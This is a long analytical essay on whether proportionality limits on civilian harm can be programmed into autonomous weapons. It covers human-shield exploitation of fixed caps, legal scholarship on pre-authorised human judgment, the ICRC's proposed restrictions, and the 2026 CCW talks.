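Human shields are much older than autonomous weapons, and any attacker who cares about civilians gives an enemy some reason to use them. *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014) points out that this incentive would remain even if the law allowed unlimited harm to shields, since many countries would still hold back for moral reasons or to protect their reputation. With a fixed limit, the enemy can also be certain how many civilians are enough to prevent an attack.

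A fixed cap on civilian casualties can also let an enemy use human shields to protect more important targets. According to *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), shields work only when there are enough civilians around a relatively minor target, such as an arms depot, and will not protect a missile launcher that is ready to fire. That holds when a commander weighs harm against advantage. Under a single cap for all targets, enough civilians to exceed the cap would protect the launcher as well as the depot.

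### What the law says about shields

The ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields* describes the ban on using human shields as customary law in every kind of armed conflict. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, forbids using civilians to make a place immune from attack. Under Article 51(8), an attacker still has duties towards civilians when an enemy breaks this rule, so a programmer can't simply leave shields out of the civilian count.

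Lawyers disagree about whether human shields count in full when judging proportionality. The British military manual says that the enemy's unlawful conduct "may be taken into account" in that judgment. Some lawyers read this as allowing shields to count for less, a view that an article in Just Security rejects. Others would exclude only people who choose to act as shields. *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* describes a proposal by Amnon Rubinstein and Yaniv Roznai not to count these volunteers as civilians in the calculation.

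Neither approach is easy to encode. A camera can't show whether people on a roof volunteered, were forced to go there or live in the building. Discounting shields may also give the enemy a reason to put more people in danger. If the limit were five and each shield counted as half a civilian, six shields would count as three and the weapon would attack. The enemy would need 11 shields to exceed the limit.

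An enemy might also exploit the limit by deceiving the weapon's sensors, so that it detects civilians who aren't there or misses those who are. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to "spoofing" and other deception, and compares using a weapon whose effects they can't anticipate to firing blind. Faking civilians is less harmful than using real human shields, since it puts nobody in danger at first. But if the attacker responds by programming the weapon to ignore doubtful detections, the weapon may ignore real civilians too.

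### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the limit secret makes it harder for an enemy to know how many civilians it must place near a target to prevent an attack. Armies already classify many details of their estimation methods. But secrecy doesn't stop users or software from exploiting the limit, because they have the number, and an enemy can still infer it from past attacks. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the limit is too high. An army could partly address this problem by publishing how it sets limits and the range they fall in, while keeping the figure for each mission secret.

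Varying the limit at random might stop enemies from inferring it, but the law restricts how it can vary. If the target can justify at most five deaths, the software may only lower the limit. Suppose it picks a limit from one to five at random for each mission. Six civilians would still protect the depot every time, and three would now protect it on 40% of missions. Random limits above five would weaken the incentive to use human shields, but only by permitting attacks that the commander considers excessive. Varying the limit with the target's importance is easier to defend, because six civilians would no longer protect a missile launcher. However, commanders would have to keep the values up to date, and users would have a reason to exaggerate a target's importance.

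A cumulative cap prevents the split attack, but only if the software applies it to the whole plan before the first strike. With a cap of five deaths across the three buildings, software that checked the total strike by strike would destroy the first building, kill four people and then stop. If the headquarters could keep working from the other two buildings, the strike would have killed those people for very little gain. A daily or weekly cap also resets, so planners can divide an attack between two periods. If earlier strikes use up the cap, it may block a later attack that is lawful and more important.

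Having an officer review estimates near the limit, for example those from three to seven deaths, addresses the sharp boundary between five and six. But review takes time and needs a radio link, and it creates a new boundary at three, which gives users and planners a reason to produce estimates of two. The most serious underestimates may also be too low to trigger review, as when the software estimates one death from a strike that would kill eight people.

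Officers should therefore also review a random sample of the strikes that pass easily. If they check one in ten, and 20 strikes have manipulated estimates, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers need their own information about who is in the building, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal a false assumption. The review must also happen before the strike to save anyone, so some strikes will have to wait for it even when the weapon's estimate is far below the limit.

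## Does a limit set in advance keep a human judgment in the attack?

An officer in radio contact with a weapon can review a strike and refuse it. If the weapon attacks after losing contact, the last human judgment behind the strike is the one the commander made before launch. Under this pre-authorisation, the commander approves a trade-off between civilian harm and military advantage before anyone knows the particular target, time and place. Defenders of preset limits think this keeps the human judgment and only moves it earlier. Critics reply that the commander has approved a type of strike, and that nobody has judged the particular strike that kills people.

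### The case for an earlier judgment

Heller argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people programmed before they activated it, and decides nothing itself. When it kills, the people who chose which kinds of persons and objects it would attack have decided to kill. On this view, a limit of one civilian death per tank is an ordinary human judgment made before the attack.

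Zając compared such a weapon to a pilot who follows limits set by senior officers. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) retells a fuller example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer reviews and approves a target. Staff brief a fighter pilot and load the details into the aircraft's computer. Bad weather then hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the computer's suggested moment of release and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Ekelhof concludes that armed forces distribute control over an attack among many people, and that it is a mistake to look only at the last one.

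A judgment made before an attack may also be better than one made during it. Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is never overcome by fear. He cites decades of psychological research showing that danger and uncertainty badly distort people's decisions. This supports Winter's point that people judge more calmly in advance than under fire, though a commander at headquarters knows less about the scene of the strike.

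Jensen argues, more radically, that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an analysis but does not require a human to complete it. In his view, commanders remain responsible for the weapons they send out, but the legal test should be how well the rules were applied, whether by a human or a machine.

If Jensen is right, the law does not require the human judgment that Heller finds in the programming. But Jensen's argument covers only machines that can apply the proportionality rule, and he accepts that states must not field a weapon that can't. Heller concedes that machines will have difficulty applying the rule in some environments, mainly because military advantage is hard for them to assess. Only Heller's argument could justify using a weapon that can't assess advantage, and the commander's earlier judgment would have to be good enough for every strike that follows.

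### Approving a type of strike

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time force is used. Heller replies that a human has already decided, but in his own description that decision is about which kinds of targets to attack. Suppose a commander approves strikes on any tank in a sector if no more than one civilian is likely to die. The weapon later destroys a tank and kills a woman sheltering behind it. The commander is responsible for her death, but never considered whether destroying that particular tank was worth it.

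Ekelhof's pilot is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The pilot judged almost nothing, but the targeting cell had examined that target, whereas nobody at any level had examined the target in the tank example.

A hospital's standing orders are a closer comparison. A doctor may authorise nurses to give a drug to any patient with a temperature above 39°C. The order is a real medical judgment about a type of case, and it is sound for most patients, but it doesn't account for an allergy unless the doctor wrote an exception. A nurse who notices the allergy can stop and call the doctor, whereas a weapon out of contact with its operators has only the exceptions that people wrote beforehand.

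Having a person present at the moment of the strike does not guarantee a human judgment. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen cites, argue that someone does not exercise real control by pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. A commander who spent an hour studying a building the day before may have judged the attack on it far better than an operator who approves a strike in five seconds. When the person makes the judgment therefore matters less than whether they considered the facts that determine if this particular strike is proportionate.

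### Can anyone write the judgment down?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment. They said such judgment requires abilities that robots can't have, such as moral imagination or the capacity to perceive a fact as a moral reason. They also argued that even if a robot made the same choices as a good person, it would not make them for the right reasons. They compared such a robot to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is unmoved by the harm he causes.

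Machine learning answers only part of the first argument. A model doesn't need a list of rules, since it can learn patterns that nobody can state, but it may predict what people would say about familiar cases and still lack whatever lets them recognise an unfamiliar one.

A better reply is that a preset limit can work without reproducing moral judgment, as long as it forbids every attack that good judgment would forbid. It may forbid many others too. The rule "attack only this class of warship, and only if no other vessel is within 20 kilometres" contains almost nothing about what makes an attack proportionate, yet nearly every attack it permits may be proportionate. The philosophers would still find exceptions, such as a warship that has just taken hundreds of shipwrecked civilians on board, but the programmer can narrow the rule to exclude the exceptions that people foresee. The philosophers'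 argument is therefore strong against a broad rule for a crowded place and much weaker against a narrow rule for an empty one.

Heller's position suggests an answer to the argument about reasons, which is that the people who programmed the weapon have reasons even though the weapon has none. That answer works only for strikes to which their reasons apply. A commander may have accepted one civilian death because destroying a tank would weaken the enemy's army. If the tank turns out to be an abandoned wreck, that reason does not justify the death.

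Taylor Woodcock (2023), in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, treats proportionality as a practice of legal reasoning in which people exercise their agency. She was writing about software that advises commanders, and she argues that a program which recommends an answer on proportionality does something substantively different from assessing it. If proportionality is a standard for the quality of a decision, an acceptable number is not enough. A commander who copies last week's limit of one death without asking what has changed has made a poor decision, even if that limit is defensible.

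Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, disagrees. He accepts that the proportionality rule developed around the "reasonable military commander" but does not think it is tied to commanders' judgment, so the standard could be adapted to machines. The people near the target may also care more about how many of them die than about how well the commander reasoned. But the reasoning matters in practice, because a commander who has thought about why one death is acceptable, unlike someone who copied the figure, knows which changes would make it unacceptable and can build them into the weapon's instructions.

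Giving reasons also lets other people challenge a decision. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, again quoted by Jensen, suggests that the law's terms may be vague by design, so that others can later make a commander defend a decision by explaining how the situation looked. A commander who set a limit for a whole sector can defend that limit, but can't explain how a particular strike looked if they never considered that strike.

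### "Any and all possible strikes"

The ICRC derives a demanding test from the same gap in the commander's knowledge. It argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't hand that determination to a machine process. Once they have activated an autonomous weapon, it acts without them, so they can make their legal assessment only beforehand. The ICRC concludes that, since they don't yet know which strike will happen, they have to assess every strike that could.

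This is why the ICRC requires "any and all possible strikes", over the weapon's whole area and active period, to comply with the law. Users must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. The ICRC thinks users can do this only under strict limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, because otherwise there are too many possible outcomes to assess.

The argument depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. In support, it cites a landmine treaty under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays the mine.

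Planners could not examine every possible strike individually. If they divided a town into 200 street sections and a day into ten-minute periods, they would have 200 × 144 = 28,800 combinations of place and time. They don't need to examine each one if they can find limits on harm and advantage that hold for all of them. Let H be the greatest civilian harm that any foreseeable strike could cause, and A the smallest military advantage that any of them could bring. If H would not be excessive in relation to A, then no foreseeable strike is disproportionate. For a weapon that attacks radars on an uninhabited plain, H is close to zero and A is the value of the least useful radar, so one judgment covers every strike. In the town, H might be a full bus and A might be an abandoned truck with no military value, so the test cannot show that every strike would be proportionate.

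A preset limit on deaths can help an attack pass this test, but only to the extent that the weapon's estimates are sound. If its sensors could plausibly miss eight people indoors, a limit of one death does not reduce H to one. The limit also does not raise A, which may be zero.

### Does the duty to verify a target survive the launch?

The ICRC's solution depends on people being able to finish the legal work before they activate the weapon. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that they can't. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified.

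A commander can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes from the treaty's wording, court judgments and military manuals that the duty to verify targets applies to the specific person or object to be attacked. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, for example, putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty. When commanders send a weapon to find its own target, they have no specific object to verify at activation, so part of the duty remains after launch.

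Anyone who reserves legal assessments for humans must therefore either conclude that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful, as some scholars do but the ICRC does not, or accept that a machine may carry out part of the assessment. Sari prefers the second option. He argues that Article 57 imposes duties on the people who plan attacks but doesn't restrict the tools they use to fulfil them.

Sari extends the reasoning to proportionality. He argues that nobody can assess the harm or the advantage without knowing the nature, function, location and surroundings of the actual target. He also argues that the proportionality rule doesn't apply until that target has been selected. This second claim is doubtful, because the treaty requires planners to refrain from deciding to launch an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and a commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market has made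 such a decision before the weapon selects a target. It is more natural to say that the rule applies at launch and afterwards.

Sari's main point applies only partly to proportionality. Verification requires establishing what a particular object is, which no general statement can do, but proportionality is a comparison of two amounts, which a general statement can sometimes settle. If there are no civilians or civilian buildings anywhere in the search area, a strike on any enemy radar there is proportionate, and the commander can know this without knowing which radar the weapon will find. The weapon still has to establish that it has found an enemy radar inside the area, but that factual check leaves the commander's value judgment intact. Where no such general statement is true, as in the town, Sari's reasoning applies in full, because whether a strike is proportionate depends on facts that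 nobody knows at launch.

The lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, holds a similar view. He accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, provided they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

Sari sees three ways to comply with the proportionality rule after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to people for assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though he thinks current AI isn't sophisticated enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which demands less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful. This third option amounts to a preset limit of zero. Sari rejects the ICRC's theory, but the option leads to much the same practice as the ICRC's proposal to use these weapons only where civilians are absent.

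### Who cancels an attack when contact is lost?

The ICRC infers from the continuing duty to cancel or suspend a disproportionate attack that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. The treaty does not specify who must notice that an attack has become disproportionate, and once the radio link fails, people at headquarters who learn of it can't stop the attack.

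Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, point out that this problem is old, since a thrown rock can't be called back either. Jensen agrees that some attacks can't be cancelled after launch, and says the duty to cancel then ends at launch. Yet he also requires every autonomous weapon to be able to cancel an attack, based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors. The two positions are consistent if flight time is what matters. Very little can change while a shell is in the air, but after a weapon has searched for hours, the situation it was sent into may no longer exist.

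A weapon that is out of contact can respond only to changes it can sense. Sari reports the manufacturer's account that the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that hunts radars, breaks off automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. The radar's silence is a poor guide to whether the strike has become unlawful, so this only resembles cancellation. The radar may still be a lawful target after it switches off, and refugees may arrive beside it while it is still transmitting. The designers could add a camera that looks for people, but no sensor on the weapon would reveal that the commander had called off the offensive or that the enemy had agreed to a ceasefire.

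For changes like these, people have to act before they lose contact. The ICRC would require a weapon that users can't monitor and switch off to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a separate backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. A timer is the simplest version, but it stops the weapon at a set time whether or not anything has changed, so it doesn't count as cancelling the attack. If the ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch and the timer runs for an hour, nobody can perform the duty to cancel the attack during the remaining 50 minutes.

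The law requires only what is feasible, so a commander isn't necessarily at fault if a link fails unexpectedly. That excuse is weaker if the commander expected jamming or chose a weapon with no link when one with a link was available. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may sometimes require the attacker to choose the autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention.

### Three weapons compared

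Suppose a commander launches three weapons. The first is a cruise missile that takes 30 minutes to reach a headquarters building her staff have studied. It is not autonomous, because people picked the target. The second loiters over a search area for an hour and attacks enemy radars, as the Harpy does. The Harpy NG can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source that Jensen cites, so a commander would have to set the one-hour limit. The third, which is hypothetical, hunts several types of military vehicle in a town for a day. The row on changed plans is based on the assumption used in the earlier example of the tank on the road, that plans change at random about once every twelve hours.

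| | Cruise missile, 30 minutes | Radar hunter, one hour | Vehicle hunter in a town, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target known at launch | This building | A type of radar | Several types of vehicle |
| Place and time known at launch | Both, almost exactly | Somewhere in the area, within the hour | Somewhere in town, within the day |
| Expected civilian harm | Estimated for this building | None, if the area is uninhabited | Varies by street and hour |
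| Military advantage | Judged for this building | At least that of the least useful radar | Possibly none |
| Chance that plans have changed by the end | 4% | 8% | 86% |
| Task left to the weapon | Reach the building | Match a signal to a stored list | Identify vehicles, estimate harm, choose between targets |
| What staff can still change by radio | Divert or abort, if the missile has a link | Recall the weapon or shrink the area | Refuse individual strikes, if they watch all day |

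The commander who ordered the missile strike has judged this attack. Her staff considered this building, the people likely to be inside and the reason for destroying it. Her judgment can still be wrong, for example if visitors arrive while the missile is in flight.

The radar hunter's commander has judged a set of strikes that differ very little in the features that matter for proportionality. The weapon recognises its target by the hostile signal, the same feature that puts the radar in the category she approved, so Sari describes the match as a direct application of the human classification. The main danger is that a crew drives a mobile radar into a village and switches it on there. If the village is inside the search area, that strike is foreseeable and the commander has to include it in her assessment. She can address this by leaving the village out of the search area.

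Daniele Amoroso would be stricter. In a passage that Sari quotes, he accepts a proportionality calculation made at the planning stage only for weapons that cannot loiter and are used on deliberate missions against planned targets. This would disqualify the radar hunter even over the open sea. Loitering adds uncertainty, but how much depends on what is in the area. An hour of loitering over empty water may involve less uncertainty than a missile's 30-minute flight to an apartment block.

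Amoroso's conclusion is right for the vehicle hunter. The ICRC notes that a civilian vehicle an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army is using it. It also warns that a weapon looking for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The vehicle hunter would probably rely on learned features of a vehicle's appearance, which Sari considers a less direct application of the human classification than the radar's signal. If it found several vehicles, it would also choose between them, although the target that endangers civilians least, which an attacker has a duty to prefer, depends on where each vehicle is at that moment. The commander has authorised all these strikes but cannot judge most of them.

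The town alone does not determine whether a preset limit keeps a human judgment in the attack. If a drone had just shown ten armoured vehicles in a walled depot with nobody else inside, and the commander confined the weapon to that depot for 15 minutes, she would know nearly as much as she did about the building.

Pre-authorisation is a judgment about the attack if the commander could have described the eventual strike beforehand in every respect that affects proportionality, and would have approved it on that description. She must have considered the worst foreseeable strike, with the most harm and the least advantage, and found it acceptable by itself. The weapon must only have to make a factual check that it performs reliably in those surroundings. Any change that would overturn her decision must be unlikely while the weapon is active, detectable by the weapon, or one she can act on by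 radio. She also needs enough time and information to think about the limit, and the freedom to refuse the launch. If any of these conditions is not met, someone has to judge the strike during the attack, and if nobody can, the weapon should not fire.

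## What do states and the Red Cross say about programming proportionality?

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does most of the detailed work on what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

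At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom described their positions on human judgment, existing law and the next round of talks, but none mentioned proportionality. Their views on encoding the rule are therefore mostly implicit, but they still affect which methods a future agreement would allow.

### What states have agreed on

In 2019 the expert group affirmed that human judgment "is essential" for the use of these weapons to comply with the law, as the ICRC recalls in its position paper. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 on which the experts had provisionally reached consensus, required every use of LAWS to comply with IHL and named proportionality among the principles that users must respect. It also stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with those principles,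 and that the law places obligations on states and people, "not on machines".

States thus accept that the proportionality rule applies to these weapons and that people must be involved in applying it. The wording leaves unclear whether a commander who enters a number before launch meets that requirement.

The ICRC lists Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom among the states that measure military advantage over an attack as a whole, and also cites the US military's law of war manual. An army that takes this approach would value a radar according to the wider assault, so two armies could give identical weapons different limits for the same radar even if they valued civilian lives equally.

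### Legal judgments belong to people

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, partly because the wording of the law places its duties on people. Article 57, for example, refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks. On this view, software could forecast the damage from a blast and compare the result with a limit, but a person would have to judge whether every attack within that limit was proportionate.

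The ICRC also writes in its paper that assessing whether a person is a lawful target can't be reduced to "mathematical formulae or numerical values". That statement isn't about whether civilian harm is excessive. On proportionality, the ICRC is concerned that people must judge the attack before they know the details of the strike. The weapon will have some of those details later, but it isn't allowed to make the judgment.

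Several states that want a treaty express a similar view of human control in more general terms. Austria said that "Humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems," according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the September preparatory meeting. Panama regretted that the experts' final report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

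The December draft had included some guidance of this kind. It recommended, among other measures, "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly for the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. A weapon that used a learned weighting to determine on its own whether harm was excessive would be hard to reconcile with that measure. A preset limit could be compatible with it, provided the commander had actually assessed the strikes the limit would permit.

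A state can support a treaty without opposing encoding, since a treaty could regulate preset limits instead of banning them. Supporters also differ in what they want. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument but is open to combining binding rules with political commitments, and South Africa wants negotiations but warns against moving them outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

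### Machines may do part of the work

Türkiye came closest to defending preset limits. According to the United Nations transcript of the last formal sitting before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". It also said that paragraph 36(d), as then drafted, permitted autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Its examples were self-protection and navigation, which are much simpler than weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, but a limit on civilian deaths is also a parameter that a person can authorise beforehand.

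Italy said the adopted text recognises human judgment and control exercised "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a limit and then loses contact with the weapon could claim indirect control. Italy's statement does not specify how old the limit may be or how much the commander must know about the strikes it permits.

At the same sitting, the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the description of LAWS that the group was about to adopt distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a category of targets. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the weapon selects which objects within a category to attack, it still counts as a LAWS.

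By this test, a weapon using the value that Zając proposes for any tank in a sector would still fit the description, because the weapon would choose the tanks. It would probably not fit if staff had just observed ten armoured vehicles in a walled depot and sent the weapon against those ten. This distinction resembles the one between approving a type of strike and judging a particular attack, but it determines only which weapons the new text covers. The proportionality rule applies to both the sector attack and the depot attack.

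The UK and China were less specific in September, and neither explained how much of a legal assessment a machine may perform. The UK wanted a new mandate that was based on IHL and could win broad support. China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all. In den Bosch spoke as chair, so his explanation isn't evidence of a separate Dutch position on encoding.

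### Existing law is enough

Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. At the September meeting it said that existing law applies in full, that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance, and that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harmful effects in war.

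Russia and the United States both argue that existing laws suffice, according to ThePrint. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States sought flexibility in the text on how people exercise judgment. The United States still praised the group's agreement on why compliance requires control and human judgment. It wanted future talks to examine in more detail how existing rules apply to these weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice.

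India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked other states to recognise that countries face different security conditions. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting, names Israel among the military powers that opposed a proposal for binding negotiations, but does not report any Israeli argument about proportionality.

The claim that autonomy can reduce harm is plausible for some tasks. A more accurate weapon may destroy the same target with a smaller explosion, and Arkin pointed out that a robot need not kill to protect itself. But Russia's statement offered no evidence, and greater accuracy doesn't determine how many deaths are acceptable. If a more accurate weapon reduces expected deaths from eight to four, somebody still has to decide whether four are excessive.

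Existing law forbids disproportionate attacks with any weapon, but if each state chooses its own form of human control, each can also choose its own weighting. One army could set a limit of one civilian death per tank and another a limit of ten, and both could keep the figure secret. States disagree about what limits existing law already places on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC gives this kind of disagreement as a reason for a treaty.

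### How the ICRC's limits would reduce the judgments left to machines

The ICRC's position paper, revised in December 2025, recommends a treaty with two bans. One would cover weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't adequately understand, predict and explain. The other would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes these restrictions:

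- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships.
- Users must limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes.
- Users may activate the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. Otherwise it needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.

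The restriction on civilian presence would remove most of the proportionality problem. In the earlier choice between an ammunition train, a fuel depot and a radar, it rules out the train and the depot because attacking them would endanger civilians. The radar has an advantage of 2 and no expected deaths, so its score, M − w × H, is 2 at every weighting. Programmers therefore don't need to decide how much advantage equals one death. People still have to confirm that the radar offers some advantage and that the area is empty, but these are factual questions they can investigate before launch.

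The restriction on targets makes military advantage more predictable. A tank is military by nature, while a hotel becomes a lawful target only if the enemy uses it, for example to house troops, and may stop being one when the troops leave. The advantage of destroying a tank still varies with the commander's plans, and destroying an abandoned wreck may offer none. But a commander can estimate the lowest likely advantage more reliably for tanks than for every building the enemy might use.

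Limits on area and time reduce the number of situations that people must assess. In the earlier example of a town, a day's search covered 28,800 combinations of place and time. Confining the weapon to ten sections for one hour leaves 60. If the ten sections were empty fields, staff could check them with a drone shortly before launch, and conditions there would be less likely to change within an hour than within a day.

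The ban on targeting people would remove the need for some of the hardest classifications. The ICRC points out that a soldier who surrenders or is wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and that a sensor may not distinguish someone laying down a weapon from someone about to fire it. The ban would also prevent software from counting a civilian as a fighter, an error Schmitt and Schauss describe.

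Learned weightings would be especially hard to use under the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC says weapons that use machine learning are likely to have unpredictable effects, and it is particularly concerned about systems that change how they function after activation. Its paper doesn't cover planning software that advises people, so staff could still use a learned model to question a limit they had proposed.

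The restriction would still require some judgment. A road, fence or farm shed is a civilian object, so a literal reading of "not present" would rule out most inhabited countryside. Zając's suggestion to ignore trivial damage would make the restriction more practical, but somebody would have to decide what counts as trivial. Users would also need to know how certain to be that an area is empty, and the ICRC gives no percentage. These questions are narrower than whether delaying an armoured column by two days justifies four deaths.

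The restrictions would put armed forces at a considerable disadvantage, because they would keep autonomous weapons out of towns and away from many mixed targets. Armed forces could still lawfully attack such targets with other weapons. The disadvantage would be smaller for states that mainly want autonomous weapons for air defence or combat at sea.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how far the diplomatic text was from these recommendations. In August, the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed a new paragraph for each problem, but neither would have confined the weapons to places without civilians. Even with both, the text would have left difficult proportionality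 judgments to users and programmers.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains non-binding "elements of an instrument" that could form the basis of a treaty. According to in den Bosch, these include a description of LAWS, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on accountability.

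Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text. The main changes relevant to encoding are:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | December: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed for compliance, including with proportionality | Control and human judgment still required, according to the chair |
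| Mission parameters | December: the system should not significantly change them without human intervention | Limits on such changes absent, according to France |
| Modified weapons | December: review changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects | Provision on legal reviews absent, according to France |
| Predictability and explainability | July: both required, according to the ICRC | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
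| Ethics | December: "due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed, according to Human Rights Watch |

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has an interest in emphasising what the text lost. But Austria, Panama, Switzerland and France, all parties to the convention, also said important elements were missing.

The restriction on changing mission parameters matters most for preset limits. Schmitt and Thurnher expected software eventually to adjust its own limit on civilian deaths. The December draft would have discouraged significant changes of this kind, "including through real-time machine learning". It might still have allowed a commander to write the rule beforehand, for example one death per tank, or two per tank in a group of five, because the weapon would then apply its parameters without changing them. If France's account is right, the adopted text leaves both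 cases open.

The loss of the explainability requirement matters more for learned weightings. Suppose a model allows three deaths for one supply truck and none for another, and its designers can't explain the difference. If people had to be able to explain how the weapon works, lawyers would have a direct reason to reject the model. Without that requirement, they would have to argue that nobody can exercise human judgment over a limit they don't understand.

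### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties began their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

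Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to two more years of work instead of granting that mandate. Anews reports that the experts are to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and then recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

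Accounts differ about who prevented a stronger result. Khaama Press and a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding proposal, and InfoCom attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. RTS names only the United States and Russia. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that advocates blamed major military powers, including both countries. According to Stop Killer Robots, observers were excluded from many of the discussions, which makes these accounts hard to check. Türkiye also opposed a treaty, having said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

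The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference did not agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews reports that the ICRC urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference, but it operated by consensus, so a majority could not impose them.

The new mandate leaves open the main questions about encoding. States haven't decided whether a limit approved for a whole class of targets counts as human judgment about each strike, or how long such a limit may remain valid. They also haven't decided when a changed weapon needs a new legal review, and the United States said the group needed more time on that issue. An army might treat replacing a weapon's camera as a modification but raising its limit from one civilian death to ten as a routine mission setting,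 even though the higher limit could change the weapon's effects more.

States also have not agreed on outside scrutiny. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. India and the United States want states to exchange information about their practice, which could include how they set and test limits without revealing the figure for a particular mission. The US proposal would make these exchanges voluntary, so an army could keep its weighting entirely secret.

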